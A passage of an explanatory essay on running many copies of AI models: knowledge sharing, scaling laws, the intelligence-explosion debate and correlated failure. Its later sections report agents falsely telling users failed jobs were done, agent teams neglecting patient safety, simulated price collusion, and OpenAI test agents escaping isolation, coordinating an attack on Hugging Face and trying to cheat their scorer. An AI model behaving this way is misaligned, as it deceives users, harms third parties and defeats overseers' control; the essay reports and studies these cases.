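A firm can also collect records of its copies' work and train a new version on the useful parts. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for this, describes the process for customer support. If an employee edits an answer, the original becomes an example of a worse response and the edit an example of a better one. If a customer reopens a request, the software counts the first answer as a failure. The software also removes confidential details. The new version has to pass tests on recent real requests before it replaces the old one.

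The tax firm could get similar examples from rejected returns and partners' corrections. But the bakery's rejected filings are only two cases among thousands of accepted returns, most of which never needed the schedule. Someone has to notice that the two rejections matter and write enough practice cases to change the model's weights.

Training on new material can also damage old skills, because the same weights hold both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that they first observed it in small models more than 35 years ago. A tax model retrained on a busy month of bakeries' returns might handle bakeries better but foreign trusts worse. When this happens, scores on old test cases fall while scores on new ones rise. The firm can mix old examples into the new training data and keep the previous version to roll back to.

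Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep learning on the job without forgetting. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge problem and said he didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

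With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks too optimistic unless written notes count as a solution. Deployed agents still learn mainly through text files that the harness puts into their context, and their weights change only when the developer releases a new version. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik described this dependence on developers in a March 2026 paper. When conditions change, people have to collect data, design the training and rebuild the model. The researchers propose a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a third component that decides when to do each.

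Updating weights as new data comes in works better in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without losing the old ones, and the company could not keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. A factory machine either breaks down or keeps working, so the model has a clear result to learn from, which much tax work does not provide.

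### Sharing written notes

The bakery's lesson fits in one sentence: "Always attach the schedule, whatever the instructions say." The firm can add that sentence to a shared file today, and every instance that opens the file will have the complete lesson.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested whether agents serving different users benefit from one another's notes. After finishing a task, an agent records how to do that kind of task and which of the user's preferences to look up. A second step combines the new note with similar ones in a shared pool, while the preferences stay in each user's private memory. On a test of using real websites, an agent running Qwen 3.6-27B took the right step 36.9% of the time without memory, 43.1% with notes from its own user's tasks, and 47.2% when it also had shared notes. Across the four models tested, sharing added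 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points.

Those gains probably overstate what a busy tax practice would get, because the researchers had removed each user's own experience of the website being used, and they found that sharing helps most when an agent has little relevant experience of its own. On a test of personal services such as deliveries and travel, sharing added only 1.3 to 2.5 points.

However, *CoMem* (2026) reports that shared memory often made teams of agents perform worse than no memory at all. On a set of planning problems, one team's success rate fell from 67.78% to 59.53% with one memory system and to 52.80% with another. The researchers attribute this to unverified records building up from trial and error. Their own system keeps new notes private until experience has confirmed them, and it raised another team's success rate on simulated household tasks from 79.85% to 89.55%.

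A note can also be right when an agent writes it and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents scheduled meetings with a calendar program whose field for participants was labelled "attendees". The researchers then changed the label to "guests" without announcing it. Agents with earlier experience kept writing "attendees", even when the current description of the tool said "guests". The program accepted the request, ignored the unknown label and stored a meeting with no participants.

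Out-of-date experience did the most harm when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it said that priorities ran from 1 to 4 but not which was highest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with up-to-date experience 100%, and agents with out-of-date experience 23%. Even when the documentation was complete, experienced agents failed at most tasks after a change, and in 347 of the 348 failed runs they told the user that the job was done. The six models tested were not the strongest available, but they failed in the same way whether their experience came from conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills.

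Tax rules change every year, so the firm should expect this problem. Suppose the state drops the bakery's schedule next spring and starts rejecting returns that include it. At one return an hour, a junior accountant who follows an old note will file eight bad returns in a working day, and a thousand instances will file 8,000. The clearest sign is the same odd mistake appearing for many unrelated clients soon after the notes or rules change, while the agents' own reports are a poor guide.

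In experiments by Xu and colleagues, announcing the change barely helped. Having the agent check the stored result after each action worked, but it took more than twice as many calls to the model. The firm could avoid the extra calls on routine steps by giving each note a source, a date and an expiry date, and by checking the outcome the first time an agent relies on a note in a new tax year.

OpenAI seems to be building something similar for business data. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* summarises a press report about a platform called Athena, where people set shared definitions and agents write down the rules they work out for other agents to reuse. At least one customer had found OpenAI's data-analysis agent too inaccurate.

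### Clients' data

Some of what the copies learn belongs to clients, not the firm. US law makes it a crime for a tax preparer to disclose a client's return information without consent, or to use it without consent for most purposes other than preparing the return. A general lesson such as "attach the schedule" is safe to share, but a note about how a named bakery splits its income between two owners is not. Removing the name may not be enough, because the bakery could still be identified if it is the only one in town.

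Sharing personal details can also make the work worse. On a coding test, Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, which the software marked as hints from someone else. An agent running Google's Gemma 4 scored 57.6 without this access and 50.1 with it, because one person's naming rules conflict with another's.

A firm can delete a confidential note, but if it trains a model on a file it shouldn't have used, it can't find the client's figures among a trillion weights and remove them. The safe remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before that training and repeat the training without the file. The firm can look for leaks by inventing a client with an unusual name and income, putting that client's file in one place, and checking whether instances serving other people ever mention the name or the income.

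Some customers will want to prevent AI companies from accessing their data at all. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* reported that Meta planned a feature called Muse Confidential VM, which would keep users' private interactions hidden from Meta. Meta would then be unable to use those interactions to improve the assistant for other users.

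### Bandwidth against learning speed

Geoffrey Hinton has argued in talks that digital minds share knowledge far better than people because they can exchange far more information. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. Copies of a model with a trillion connection strengths, or weights, can exchange all of them, which at 16 bits each comes to 16 trillion bits. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 25,000 years to convey that much. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton credits this kind of sharing with enabling chatbots to learn thousands of times more than any one person.

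The advantage of sharing weights is smaller than the number of bits suggests, because much of what copies exchange is unnecessary. In Douillard and colleagues' work, copies shared 500 times less often than in conventional training without making the model worse, and copies using SPICE leave out most of their weights in every round. The bakery's lesson needs only the hundred bits. But sharing weights can pass on skills that nobody knows how to put into words.

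A post on inference.vc, the blog of the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, raises a different objection. Copies that share everything still gain little if each of them learns far less from an experience than a person would. Suppose that a copy learns a fraction e of what a person learns from the same experience, that N copies have different experiences, and that they share what they learn perfectly. Compared with one person, they learn at a rate of

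N × e

A large model trains on roughly 30,000 times as much text as a person reads in twenty years. If e is therefore 1/30,000, a thousand copies together learn at about a thirtieth of one person's speed, and it takes 30,000 copies to keep up with one person.

Even this formula may overestimate the gain, because it doubles the amount learned whenever the number of copies doubles. When Douillard and colleagues went from one copy to eight, perplexity fell from 16.23 to 15.02. Going from eight to 64 lowered it only to 14.96, although the copies together read eight times as much text. The model may have been too small to learn more.

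Each copy has even less to learn from when it practices long jobs. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel points out that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A person who fails can often work out which step went wrong, but standard reinforcement learning uses only the final score.

But e is much higher when a model learns from its context. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a single earlier task with a correct explanation raised success from 63% to 100%, and one copy can pass that kind of knowledge to all the others in a shared note. So Hinton's argument applies best to pretraining, where thousands of machines pool what they learn from more text than anyone could read. Huszár's objection applies to learning after release, at least for judgement and other skills that are hard to write down. Copies can still learn facts and procedures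 from one example and share them using very little bandwidth.

### A firm made of copies

Patel expects this sharing to matter more than the intelligence of any single model. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees his company through filtered reports and dashboards. He imagines a "mega-Sundar", a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. It would learn by reading summaries, exchanging internal representations directly, or having its weights precisely edited.

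The argument draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that societies innovate faster when they have more people and ideas pass more freely among them. A firm of copies would have a huge population and what Patel calls "perfect knowledge transfer". When employees leave a human firm, it loses much of what they know. A successful human firm also can't duplicate its culture in a new one, which a firm of copies could do by copying files.

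The first part of this is already possible. A firm can run many identical copies of a model, and it can duplicate a team that works well, including its notes and instructions. It can also have one model read far more reports than any executive could.

Agents on deployed teams mostly write to one another in ordinary text, which leaves out whatever they can't put into words. Merging models can recover some of what text leaves out, but the merged model often loses part of each specialist's skill. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to edit a model so that it gains a complex skill and nothing else changes. Patel suggests in a footnote that text might remain useful even if copies could exchange their internal states, because putting something into words forces them to pick out what matters.

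His firm also needs a way to tell which lessons are true. He expects profits and losses to provide the final check, as they do for human firms. That check is slow for a tax practice, because an auditor may reject an argument three years after a thousand copies have adopted it. The central AI can also learn from everything only if the firm is allowed to use everything. That is realistic for a company's own engineering records but not for its clients' tax returns.

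Patel predicts that once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's main protection from competitors will be the data and knowledge specific to its industry. This may come true well before his other predictions. A rival can rent the same model on the same day as the tax firm, but it won't have the partners' corrections to 100,000 returns or the notes that the firm's copies have tested on them.

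## Measuring how much capability more copies add

A tax firm that goes from one copy of its model to a hundred may prepare a hundred returns in the hour it used to need for one. It may finish a large company's returns in a day instead of weeks. Or the copies together may find an argument that one copy would have missed however long it worked. People call all three extra capability, but a firm can produce more without finishing any single job sooner, or finish a job sooner without coming up with any new ideas.

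More output is the easiest gain to get, and the firm can measure it by counting finished returns. Speed is valuable when a deadline is close or somebody is waiting to build on the result. New results matter most to forecasts of where AI is heading, but they are the hardest to demonstrate, because in principle one copy can do whatever a team can. One server could do the work of a team of a hundred, about a hundred times more slowly, by giving each member a turn and saving its context in between.

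Anyone who says that only a team could have done a task has to specify what held the single copy back. Often its context filled up, or it kept rereading its own mistaken reasoning and missed an error that another copy with a fresh context would have spotted. A better harness can ease both problems by letting one copy take notes, clear its context and review its own work afresh.

### An experiment to tell the gains apart

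Measuring what a team of copies adds requires giving the team and a single copy the same problem and the same total number of tokens, with no deadline for the single copy. If fifty agents each write 40 tokens a second for a day, they write about 173 million tokens in total. A single copy working at the same speed would need fifty days to write as many, which is one reason researchers seldom run this comparison.

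The experiment also needs fifty copies that work separately, with a verifier keeping the best result. Otherwise nobody can tell whether communication helped or the team just had more chances to get lucky.

| Result | What the extra copies added |
|---|---|
| The single copy reaches the team's score, but later | Speed |
| The single copy stops improving below the team's score, and the best separate copy matches the team | More attempts |
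| The single copy and the best separate copy both stay below the team | Something that came from working together |

The researchers need a strict definition of "stops improving", such as no progress while the number of tokens used increases fourfold. They should also repeat every run, because a single team could do well by luck.

Few studies use a design similar to this one. When General Reasoning let one agent write as many tokens as a trained organisation of eight specialists, the single agent recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain. But the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers found one task that only a team completed. Nobody could run the experiment for the Navier–Stokes proof, because a single copy would have needed about a century.

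Speed can also increase capability. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* gives the example of AI research, where a team that runs experiments faster produces a smarter next model, and produces it sooner, even though the team is no smarter than before.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Suppose the returns for a group of companies take one copy 100 hours. Five of those hours go on steps that must follow one another, such as deciding how to treat the group's loans before anyone starts on the returns. If N copies share the other 95 hours perfectly, the job takes 5 + 95/N hours. For a job with a sequential fraction s,

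speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s at 5%, a hundred copies finish about 17 times faster, and no number of copies can be more than 20 times faster, because the five sequential hours always remain. A firm that already has a thousand copies would gain almost nothing from a second thousand. If it instead cut the sequential part to 2.5 hours, the speed-up would rise from just under 20 times to about 39 times.

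The law applies to each job separately. One client's sequential steps can run at the same time as another's, so a firm with a thousand clients can still get nearly a thousand times the output.

Most jobs don't divide neatly into a sequential part and a parallel part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams on a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. Whenever an agent runs out of steps it can start, a coordinator puts a new agent on another step that is ready. In such a network, any copies beyond the number of ready steps have nothing to do, and the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If the 100 hours include a chain of ten one-hour steps, the job takes at least ten hours.

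People can also be the sequential part of the work. Liang (2026) models work as a series of small decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning that the agent's existing knowledge doesn't cover them and a person has to judge. Suppose a tax case has 200 decisions, 5% of them novel, and a partner spends six minutes on each novel one. She works for an hour however many copies share the rest, and a case twice as large takes her two hours. With a better AI model, perhaps only 1% of decisions would be novel and she would need 12 minutes, but her time would still grow in proportion to the size of the case. In Liang's model, this growth continues until no novel decisions remain, then stops abruptly.

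### The parallelisation exponent

Amdahl's law leaves out duplicated work and the time spent communicating and merging results, all of which increase as a team grows. Economists who study research use a different formula, in which N workers achieve as much as N^λ workers would if none of their effort were lost. The exponent λ, called the "stepping on toes" parameter, is 1 if no effort is lost and 0 if extra workers add nothing.

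| Copies | Amdahl's law, 5% sequential | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 17 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 631 |

At ten copies, Amdahl's law gives a higher figure than the exponent formula. At 10,000, it gives a far lower figure than the formula does with either exponent, because only Amdahl's law has a ceiling. Both models might fit measurements on small teams well, so those measurements aren't enough to determine how a very large team would perform.

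Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents at between 0.5 and 0.7. He treated adding agents as another way of spending tokens on a problem and compared it with letting one agent write more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his main example, in which four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. If the single agent needed T tokens, each of the four wrote T/2, and

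4^λ × T/2 = T

so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. At the top of his range, each of the four would write 38% as many tokens as the single agent, and together they would write about one and a half times as many.

The firm can calculate its bill from the same formula. A team of N copies takes 1/N^λ as long as one copy and uses N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens. Suppose one copy would finish a job in 100 hours for $50. A hundred copies would finish it in ten hours for $500 if λ is 0.5, or in about four hours for about $200 if λ is 0.7. Whenever λ is below 1, a team costs more than a single copy, and Ord's explanation for using teams anyway is that they are fast.

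OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that using four agents together, the default number, raised Sol's score from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of finding information on the web, from 88.8% to 91.9% on command-line tasks, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test. The single agent already did well, so these gains of two to three points removed about 11% to 28% of its failures. OpenAI also reports that the teams reached better results in less time, although it estimated the times by simulation rather than measuring them.

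Ord's range may be too low for very long jobs. He notes that the curves behind such estimates stop before one agent fills its context, which holds a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that point the agent has to summarize its earlier work, and Ord guesses that extra tokens would then help it somewhat less, so a team might become competitive. But ten agents that had each written 900,000 tokens would also have to rely on summaries, because they couldn't read all of one another's work.

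According to Understanding AI, Ord considers his range "very much in line with" economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, doubling a team raises its output by 41 to 62%. The similarity is a little surprising, because copies differ from people in some ways that raise λ and others that lower it. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

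Developers may be able to raise λ by training models to work together, as General Reasoning and OpenAI have begun to do. Understanding AI reports that the Microsoft and Berkeley agent teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. AI research often involves such tasks, so λ could be higher there than in Ord's data.

### Would more AI researchers speed up AI?

The value of λ matters most in AI research, because there the copies' work can increase the number of copies. If they find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can then look for the next improvement. Some forecasters expect this loop to produce an "intelligence explosion", in which each advance arrives sooner than the last. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI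 Foundation, expects AI capability to grow much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The usual economic model of the loop has two exponents:

rate of improvement ∝ N^λ ÷ S^β

S is the efficiency of the software, N is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once copies do all the research on a fixed set of chips, N grows in proportion to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

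The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | Progress slows down |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | One doubling a year |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | Endless doublings would fit into 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | Endless doublings would fit into 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 0.54 | Endless doublings would fit into 2.2 years |

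No real system could go on doubling forever, but the table shows how much a forecast depends on λ. The most optimistic forecasts assume a λ well above Ord's range. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Naam also reports that Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues assume in a September 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Since 2^1.4 is about 2.6, their λ is about 1.4, which means researchers would help one another more than they would hinder one another. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be nearly 600 times as fast on their assumption, compared with ten times as fast at λ = 0.5.

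A low λ doesn't rule out an explosion, however, because the table holds β fixed and nobody can observe β by itself. Economists infer the ratio of the two exponents from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while the research effort grew, then

λ ÷ β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose efficiency has doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years. The ratio of λ to β is then 2. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.25 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, so the explosion still happens, but more slowly. Clark reports that Ord had hoped to find a lower λ for AI agents, since that would have made an explosion less likely.

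### Naam's objection

Naam thinks the returns to extra copies don't follow a power law. He argues that the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic gains or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount as the last, or less. With logarithmic gains, if a thousand agents add 30 points to a score, a million would add 60. Such returns can't keep the loop going if each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, because the research required grows much faster than the copies' contribution.

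Naam and Ord disagree less than it seems, because they measure different things. Ord's exponent, λ, describes how many more tokens one agent would need to match a team, while Naam looks at how much better the team does on hard problems. Suppose one agent gains ten points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At λ = 0.5, a hundred agents match one agent using ten times the tokens, so they gain ten points, and 10,000 agents gain 20. The score rises only with the logarithm of the team's size, even though λ is fairly high.

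Ord's measure is the better guide for AI research if progress comes from many modest improvements, such as a change that saves 3% of the computing, because a group that can try twice as many ideas may then find nearly twice as many that work. The score on hard problems matters more if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs that current models can hardly ever make. Naam expects that a runaway loop would need such breakthroughs, but he says that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

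In an earlier essay, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop is about five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and to improve itself without human help at some point. Noam Brown of OpenAI takes a middle position. According to Understanding AI, he doubts that teams of agents will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out their making it three times faster.

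### A limit that moves

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to extrapolating any fixed exponent, concluding that the tools available at any given time limit how much research effort can be used at once. If one team needs a year to double a robot factory's productivity, λ = 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion such teams could do it in ten minutes. But the engineers have to find, install and test each improvement before they can work out the next, and no number of people can fit several rounds of that into ten minutes.

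AI research has the same problem because experiments take time. If a training run lasts two months and each run depends on the results of the last, ten runs take twenty months. More chips let a laboratory follow more lines of experiment in parallel, but finishing each line sooner would require something like faster chips or a shorter method. No laboratory could run every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion weights would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

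The limit can rise as tools improve. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates agents lets a laboratory use more of them on one project. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". If it improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI research may settle at a higher growth rate without accelerating further.

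He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects that forecasters have left out a number that hardly anyone has tried to measure. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software changes that size. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

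### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own records give a rough check on these models, although the companies use more copies, better models and more computing all at once. Naam cites OpenAI figures in which token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens stood for copies and experiments for output, λ would be

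ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.1

which is far below Ord's range. The calculation is a poor estimate of λ, though. Each experiment may be larger or better chosen than before, and many of the tokens probably went on code, analysis and abandoned ideas. OpenAI itself cautions that its figures on token use don't measure research progress. Chips may also have limited the experiments. In the six months before July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went on running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold, and chips that run those models can't run experiments at the same time.

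OpenAI's agents also still needed human help. Naam reports that they succeeded without it only 86% of the time, even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a thousand copies each attempt one such task, people then have to find and fix about 140 failures, and this human work becomes the sequential part of the process, as in Liang's model.

Better evidence of faster progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate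 in detail. The estimate also can't be used to calculate λ, because some of the help came from better models and nobody has published how much came from extra copies.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true if each new model is harder to build than the last and AI's help offsets the added difficulty.

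None of these reports shows research speeding up in proportion to the number of copies. Doubling the rate of progress would still be a very large effect, and it wouldn't require a high λ. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research effort would be enough.

### Train once, deploy many

The exponent covers only the effect of adding copies of the same model. A company with more computing power can also train a better model, which improves every copy. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output.

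The argument starts from two assumptions. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, which is reasonable for separate jobs. And developers can exchange training for inference. They might train a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run, or train less and let the model reason at greater length. If they can replace a tenfold increase in training with a 10^c-fold increase in inference, then

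output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the computing used to run the model and T is the computing used to train it. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At exactly 1, its example works out as follows.

| | Training, operations | Inference, operations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Twice the copies | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Twice the training | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 |
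| Both | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

The last row uses twice as much computing as the first and produces four times the output. A hospital can't do this with surgeons, because it would have to pay for the extra training of every surgeon it hired.

The gain is smaller if either assumption is too generous. With c at 0.5, doubling both kinds of computing gives 2.8 times the output. The result is the same if c is 1 but all the copies work on one problem with λ at 0.5. The increasing returns can also last for only a limited number of doublings, because developers can usually trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude. Past some point, a better-trained model does a given job no better, and every token takes some computing to produce. Epoch AI also leaves out prices. A tax firm that offers four times as many returns will probably have to charge less for each.

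Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips are used to train and run more AI. As the stock of chips grows, each chip can also do more work, and growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

### What copies cannot supply

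Making chips takes factories, machines and raw materials as well as expertise. Many other jobs also need things that a firm can't get by copying a file. As copies speed up the thinking, those inputs account for a larger share of the remaining time.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on analysis and planning and eight on tests in animals and patients. At λ = 0.7, a hundred copies would cut the two years to about a month. Development would still take a little over eight years, so it would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Copies could save more time by choosing better drugs to test, since most candidates fail, but measuring patients' five-year survival would still take five years.

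Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by Clark, think AI scientists will probably be "bottlenecked primarily by physical resources and empirical validation" rather than by a shortage of promising ideas. They propose a market in which AI scientists would bid for scarce laboratory time. Models can already run some laboratory equipment. On SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% at about $41 a task. But adding copies would not let a laboratory with one X-ray machine take more than one X-ray at a time.

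Data can run out in the same way. If the courts have decided only forty cases on a new tax rule, one copy can read them all in an afternoon, and another 999 copies would read the same forty. They may notice different things, but they can't find out how a judge would treat a kind of business that has never come before a court. To learn that, the firm has to wait for a new case or bring one.

A thousand copies of an AI system could draft a thousand legal appeals overnight, but each client has to agree to the appeal, and someone with the right to appear in court has to argue it. If the court hears ten of these appeals a month, the last client will wait more than eight years.

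## What goes wrong when one system is run many times

If a tax model misreads a new law, the thousand appeals its copies draft overnight will probably all contain the same mistake. A thousand lawyers would also make mistakes, but they would seldom all make the same one.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose any tax preparer, human or AI, has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. If a thousand accountants each handle one client, about ten returns will be wrong, and the chance of more than 25 wrong returns is less than one in 50,000. If copies of one model handle all thousand clients, there is a 99% chance that every return is right and a 1% chance that all thousand are wrong. The average is ten wrong returns either way. But a firm with enough staff and money to redo 25 returns will almost certainly survive the accountants' errors, while the model's error could ruin it.

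The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions depend on shared models, they may fail together. When one bank makes a bad decision, the others can normally take over its customers, but they may not be able to if they all took the same advice. Using models from several developers would help only partly, since their mistakes overlap.

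Identical copies also make an attacker's work easier. Someone who finds wording that makes one instance of the tax model reveal a client's income can use it on all the others, whereas a fraudster has to learn what works on each human clerk.

Even a very rare flaw matters when a model runs often enough. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run a million copies that each do ten tasks a day, the harmful behaviour will occur about a hundred times a day.

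### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Copies can behave worse in a team than any of them would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. In one test, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that a missed case was fatal. They asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

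27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, so the results showed how far the agents would sacrifice safety to save money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But when the job was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

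Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. A manager had divided the program among eight coders. They seldom ran the whole program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it was missing patients. Some who did discover it treated the problem as outside their part of the job. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4.

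Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program. The written requirements alone made the coders more cautious but no more likely to test the program. Combining the two measures also worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for clients with unethical aims.

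All five models came from Anthropic, and on the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. The remedy also has a drawback, since a more cautious sepsis program treats more healthy people. Still, it would cost a tax firm little to try. If forty instances are preparing returns for forty subsidiaries, the firm can have one more instance check the whole group's returns together and correct any of them.

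### Copies that help one another

Besides neglecting a goal in their instructions, as the sepsis teams did, copies might cooperate on something nobody asked for. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider this especially likely among instances of one system, because they would probably share goals. They add that AI systems with different goals could also work together against people's interests if each gained from it.

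AI agents have colluded in simulations. MINT Research describes an experiment in which models from several developers ran competing vending businesses for a simulated year. Their only instruction was to run the business profitably. Another model judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements. About a fifth of the flagged emails, or under 3% of the total, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Google's Gemini 3 Pro to charge the same prices for drinks and snacks.

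A much larger case involved real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because of mistakes in the test.

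These agents developed a structure without being given one. One agent became the main coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. As its activity declined, other coordinators became more important. The agents adopted shared terms for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, but they still duplicated some efforts and got into conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to.

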